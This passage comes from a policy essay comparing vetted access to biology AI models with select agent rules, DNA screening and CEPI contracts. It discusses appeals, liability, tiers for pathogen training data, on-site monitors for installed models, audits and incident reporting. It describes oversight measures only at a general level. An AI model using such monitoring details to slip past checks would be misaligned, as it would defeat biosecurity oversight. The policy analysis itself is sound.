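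| DNA screening, 2026 policy | Suppliers vet buyers; NIST tests the screening | Synthetic DNA and RNA | Suppliers and their customers | Grant recipients can lose federal funding | The policy and its standards | Suppliers can refuse an order; agencies can withdraw funding |
| CEPI | CEPI vets developers | Money and expertise | Governments and foundations | Usually the developer, unless a government indemnifies it | The access policy, but not most full contracts | CEPI can stop funding; the contract governs disputes |
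| Vetted AI access | A company vets institutions, including public ones | Use of a model | The company or the customer, depending on the programme | Under OpenAI's biology terms, mostly the customer | General criteria and model tests, but not the number of approved bodies | The company can withdraw access; no published right of appeal |

The two permission schemes differ most on appeals. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory that loses its registration has 30 days to appeal, and a person who loses access has 180. Agencies must answer these appeals but don't have to grant them. OpenAI lets rejected applicants to Rosalind Biodefense apply again, but has published no right of appeal. In a separate programme that only awards research credits, Anthropic calls its decisions "final and binding". That seems fair for free credits, but a public laboratory could need a way to appeal if a company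 denied it access to the best biology model during an outbreak.

American law protects vaccine makers from most liability claims because the government wants them to take part. OpenAI's biology terms instead make most customers cover claims that arise from their own misuse. This gives laboratories a good reason to supervise their staff, but it doesn't settle who would pay if a laboratory acted properly and the model's mistake led to harm.

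### Does the state always set the terms?

In most of the earlier partnerships, a public body sets the terms, which a private one can accept or decline. BARDA can cancel a company's contract, and the CDC can stop a university from keeping anthrax. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI decides whether a public-health agency qualifies for access. When OpenAI opened the model to government partners in May, R&D World observed that the company was setting its own terms because the federal government had just declined to set common ones. The order President Trump signed a few days later didn't cover biology, so it left this arrangement in place.

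Earlier biosecurity partnerships varied in who vetted whom and who set the terms. Private DNA suppliers have checked orders from government laboratories for years. About 42% of the institutions in the Select Agent Program belong to federal, state or local governments, so much of that programme involves one part of government licensing another. During the pandemic, vaccine makers could dictate terms to countries that badly needed doses. Argentina's talks with Pfizer stalled in 2020 over the company's demands for legal protection, and Argentina changed its law the next year before signing a contract.

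AI access still differs in how many roles the company has. OpenAI writes the admission criteria, applies them, sells the product and reconsiders its own refusals. DNA suppliers were in a similar position while screening was voluntary, but NIST will now write the standards and test the screening software for federally funded orders. That rule, which includes verification and penalties, came 17 years after the industry's first consortium and still doesn't cover private buyers. AI companies may follow the same route, but a similar timeline would run into the 2040s, and agencies that use their models would probably want a rule sooner.

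### Is a model so different from a vial?

Someone who wants to steal a pathogen has to get into the building where it is stored, and officials have to find every sample to get it back. An approved AI account can be in use on another continent a minute after someone steals its password, but the company can close it almost as quickly. This suggests that AI companies should watch for theft more closely than laboratories do, but can recover from it faster.

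That comparison overstates the security of both the freezer and the account. Microbes multiply, so a thief needs to take only a tiny amount. Samples can also get out without theft, as when Dugway sent live anthrax to 194 recipients. Registered laboratories also transfer samples legally, and officials approved 231 transfers in 2024, including 53 imports. A laboratory that gives up its registration must prove that it has destroyed its samples or sent them to another registered laboratory.

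Closing an account doesn't take back the answers its user has already received. A company also can't switch off a copy of its model that runs on a customer's own system, as the Defense Department's copies of Claude do. After Anthropic's shutdown in June, some cybersecurity organisations could still use an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, which cited Bloomberg.

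Benchtop DNA machines now fall somewhere between the two. The machine stands in the customer's laboratory, but under the new policy it can usually print a sequence only after approved software has checked it. An installed AI model could work similarly. The agency would keep its data in the building, and a monitor on its own system would have to approve certain kinds of request before the model answered them. Most of the checking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 happens after it answers, so OpenAI would have to accept some of the false alarms it chose to avoid.

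### Putting pathogen data into tiers

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the logic of licensing to AI at an earlier stage, by controlling the most dangerous new data that developers could use to train biology models. Nearly all biological data would stay open. The paper's five Biosecurity Data Levels and laboratory biosafety levels have similar names, but the two scales don't correspond.

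| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biology | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed accounts, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Confirmed identity and a physical security key |
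| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

The secure environment is the most useful part of the idea. Scientists would send their software to the data instead of downloading the data, and a reviewer would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already analyze patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop scientists from taking the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material out of the environment.

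There is some evidence that controlling data can limit a model's abilities. Developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain virus data, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the people behind the tier proposal later added such data to Evo 2, and its predictions improved. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If that becomes common, the boundaries between the proposal's levels will be in the wrong places.

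The unexplained genomes from the outbreak team's twenty virus samples would probably fall under BDL-1. Once the team had laboratory measurements showing which mutations weakened vaccine protection, the combined data could move up to BDL-3 or higher. Because an outbreak is a bad time to introduce an approval process, the proposal would lift restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Someone would still have to decide when an outbreak is significant, and the first twenty cases might not qualify.

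Congress would have an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, local or regional committees would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying projects itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. Unlike the new DNA policy, the rules would also cover privately funded research. Bloomfield and colleagues based several of these features on complaints about the NIH, whose committees can take months to release human genetic data and whose refusals are hard to challenge.

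They also criticise older rules for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", because people interpret that test differently, but their own definitions of the levels use almost the same words. They sensibly want the Board to replace these definitions with precise lists of viruses, data types and quantities, but this leaves the hardest part of the work for later.

The proposal would do little about GPT-Rosalind or Mythos in the short run. It covers only new data, so developers could keep using data already in public archives such as GenBank. General-purpose models also learn much from papers and textbooks, which the levels mostly don't cover. Data controls could still make it harder to build future specialised models, particularly ones that anyone can download. No company would be checking who uses those models, so limiting their training data may be one of the few controls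 available.

### What agencies and companies could borrow

Individual checks would fill a gap in OpenAI's published steps, which don't include checking each scientist whom an approved laboratory adds. A company can't simply ask the FBI for a records check, though, so extending the select agent checks to AI users would probably take an act of Congress. An easier first step would be to accept a current select agent approval, which nearly 9,000 people already have, as part of the evidence about a user. The approval couldn't be a requirement, since many epidemiologists never handle dangerous microbes and foreign scientists usually have no American approval.

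Regular inspections would show whether an institution does what it promised on its application. OpenAI requires customers to give access only to people with an approved need and to remove it promptly when that need ends. An inspector could test this in an hour by comparing the list of active accounts with the staff list. The Belfer Center proposes that government-licensed private auditors check the safeguards of frontier models, and the same auditors could visit some of the users. Laboratories could also do some of the inspections themselves. A proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would add annual internal inspections to the select agent rules.

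Incident reports currently go mainly from customers to AI companies. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to report suspected misuse, but don't require the company to tell other customers or the public. In the Select Agent Program, laboratories must report a theft, loss or release immediately, and a section of the U.S. Code's *General Powers and Duties* requires an annual report to Congress. AI companies could publish similar yearly totals for stolen accounts, confirmed misuse, suspensions and mistaken refusals, without naming the agencies involved.

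Readers would have to interpret those totals carefully. HHS counted 83 reports of theft, loss or release in the nearly four years from February 2003, whereas laboratories filed 282 such reports in 2024. Since none of the 2024 releases made anyone ill, much of the increase probably comes from better reporting. A company with no reported incidents may not be looking for them, so a health agency should be wary of choosing a supplier because it has reported none.

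Some details should stay secret. The 2030 DNA screening targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). A dishonest customer who didn't know which suppliers were weak would then probably get caught, but with a public list of failures he could pick a weak one. Monrad and colleagues therefore want to keep attackers uncertain. AI companies could likewise publish how many institutions failed an inspection without naming them.

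None of this would need a huge staff. The figures below assume 500 approved institutions with ten users each. The hours per task are invented, but the rate of incident reports is the Select Agent Program's rate for 2024.

| Feature | Amount of work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual checks | 5,000 users, once every three years, 1 hour each | About 1,700 |
| Inspections | 500 institutions, once every three years, 80 hours each | About 13,300 |
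| Incident reports | 1.2 per institution each year, 3 hours each | 1,800 |

The total is about 16,800 hours, or between ten and eleven full-time staff. Inspections account for most of it, and doing more of them remotely would reduce the total. Laboratories would also have to spend their own staff time, which would be hardest for small ones that may already struggle to name a security lead. Slow approvals could be the largest burden. If AI access took as long as some select agent registrations, companies would have replaced the model several times before the laboratory could use it, so any public scheme should have a deadline for decisions and a faster route during outbreaks.

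Access clauses like CEPI's would address a different risk, that an institution loses access to the model when it needs it most. A contract could require notice before a suspension and reserve some capacity for countries with an outbreak. OpenAI already sets an access condition for the developers it sponsors, whose projects should be "licensed or distributed for maximal public benefit". CEPI's right to bring in another manufacturer is harder to copy, because an AI company is very unlikely to give its weights to a competitor. The closest substitute would be a right to keep using an installed copy for several months after a dispute begins.

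A clause guaranteeing continued access would limit the company's freedom to change or withdraw the model, and the company might charge more in return. CEPI's experience with Moderna suggests that a customer who contributes little can't expect much from such a clause, and an agency that pays $1 for a year's access contributes very little. The agency would have more leverage if it offered something the company couldn't easily get elsewhere, such as expert testers or unpublished outbreak data, on the condition that its access continued.
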